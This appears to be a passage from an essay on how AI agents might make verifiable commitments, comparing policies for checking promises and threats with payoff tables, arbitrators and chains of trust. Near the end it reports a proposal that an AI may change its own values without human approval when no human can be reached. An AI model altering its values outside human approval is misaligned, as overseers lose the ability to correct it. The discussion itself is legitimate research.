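The agents must also honour the milder outcome. The loser of a simulated war has to hand over real resources, and if it can refuse, the agents face Fearon's problem again. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* looks for improvements that need only promises whose breach others can see. One is disarmament, a commitment not to use certain actions. Another is a commitment to act in the real game on the result of a token game, in which players only announce moves. A third is a commitment to make their actions depend on what they would otherwise have done, if they can credibly reveal it. In the worked example, the agents could give up the weapon that turns a clash from 0 into −100. Everyone would see if one of them used it anyway, but only after the harm was done.

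### Three policies

A developer, regulator or standards body could leave AI commitments unverifiable, improve checks for everyone, or improve checks only for cooperative commitments. The policies affect threats, promises and errors as follows:

| Policy | Threats | Promises | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave commitments unverifiable | Free agents gain little by binding, but nobody can identify the stubborn ones | Agents can't rely on one another's promises | Agents may trust poor checks that they improvise themselves |
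| Improve checks for everyone | Binding pays once the checks are accurate enough | Agents can keep peace and trade deals | Checks pass through middling accuracy, where one-sided threats are most dangerous |
| Improve checks for cooperative commitments only | Binding pays through automatic devices, or if evidence leaks | Agents can keep many of the same deals | A false pass can expose an honest agent to betrayal |

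The balance between threats and promises depends on how often agents need each. Suppose that one encounter in five is the Prisoner's Dilemma from the start of this section and the others are the commitment race. No agents are stubborn, checks are perfect where they exist, and checks on promises reveal nothing about threats. Each agent's average payoff is then:

| Conflict payoff c | No checks | Checks for everyone | Checks for promises only |
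|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.4 | 4.36 | 5 |
| −20 | 4.4 | 4.87 | 5 |
| −100 | 4.4 | 4.97 | 5 |
| −100, but agents bind 40% of the time | 4.4 | −8.4 | 5 |

When c is 0, checks for everyone are better than no checks if more than about 21% of encounters need a promise. When c is −100, that threshold falls to about 1.3%, because rational agents hardly ever bind themselves when conflict is so bad. But if agents misjudge the danger and keep binding themselves 40% of the time, the threshold at −100 is about 85%. The case for keeping commitments unverifiable is therefore weak unless agents are reckless.

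The argument that commitments are easy to fake implies leaving them unverifiable, although neither Leskelä nor DiGiovanni recommends this. Apart from the loss of believable promises, the main objection is that commitments may not stay unverifiable. Leskelä thinks the successors of opaque early AI systems might redesign themselves to be readable so they can gain from trade. In the example, an agent gains up to 3 units from a believable promise, so it has a strong reason to make itself readable. If people did nothing, the agents would then develop checks on their own, and people would have no say over which commitments those checks favour.

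Theorems by Tennenholtz and by DiGiovanni and Clifton are the best arguments for giving everyone better tools to verify commitments. They show that fully transparent agents can cooperate in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma and avoid wars caused by secrets. But both results assume perfect tools, and real ones will be poor at first. Agents could also lock in incompatible demands before they have access to the tools, as in the 60% example.

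DiGiovanni favours the remaining policy, which he calls "differential progress on cooperative commitments". Leskelä suggests that AI systems could carry it out by jointly building an arbitrator, a much more capable system that verifies their commitments. They could give it a few rules against aggression so that nobody could use it for extortion. Most participants would want such rules, since extortion lowers the total value available. But the arbitrator would need far more computing power than any agent it judged, and its running costs might exceed the gains from the deals it made possible. A cheaper alternative is a chain of trust. If A and C can't read each other but both can trust B, then B can vouch for their agreement.

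The hardest objection is that many commitments are both promises and threats. "I will keep the peace if you accept 3 units" is both a promise of peace and a threat of war, and Fearon's declining state needs a threat to make peace possible. An arbitrator would have to decide which demands count as extortion, and agents that favour different bargaining solutions would disagree about that as well as about the split. The arbitrator could avoid some of these disputes by certifying only narrow promises, such as not using a particular weapon, and refusing to certify any demand about how to divide a resource.

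Even then, an agent could build an automatic device without going to the arbitrator. Others could discourage this by committing to ignore threats made outside the arbitrator, but that works only if threateners know about the policy before they build the device, so it is most useful when agents adopt it early. Early choices can also rule out safe Pareto improvements. DiGiovanni gives the example of developers who forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war killed everyone who could approve the change, the AI could no longer adopt a surrogate goal. He suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI can't reach any human.
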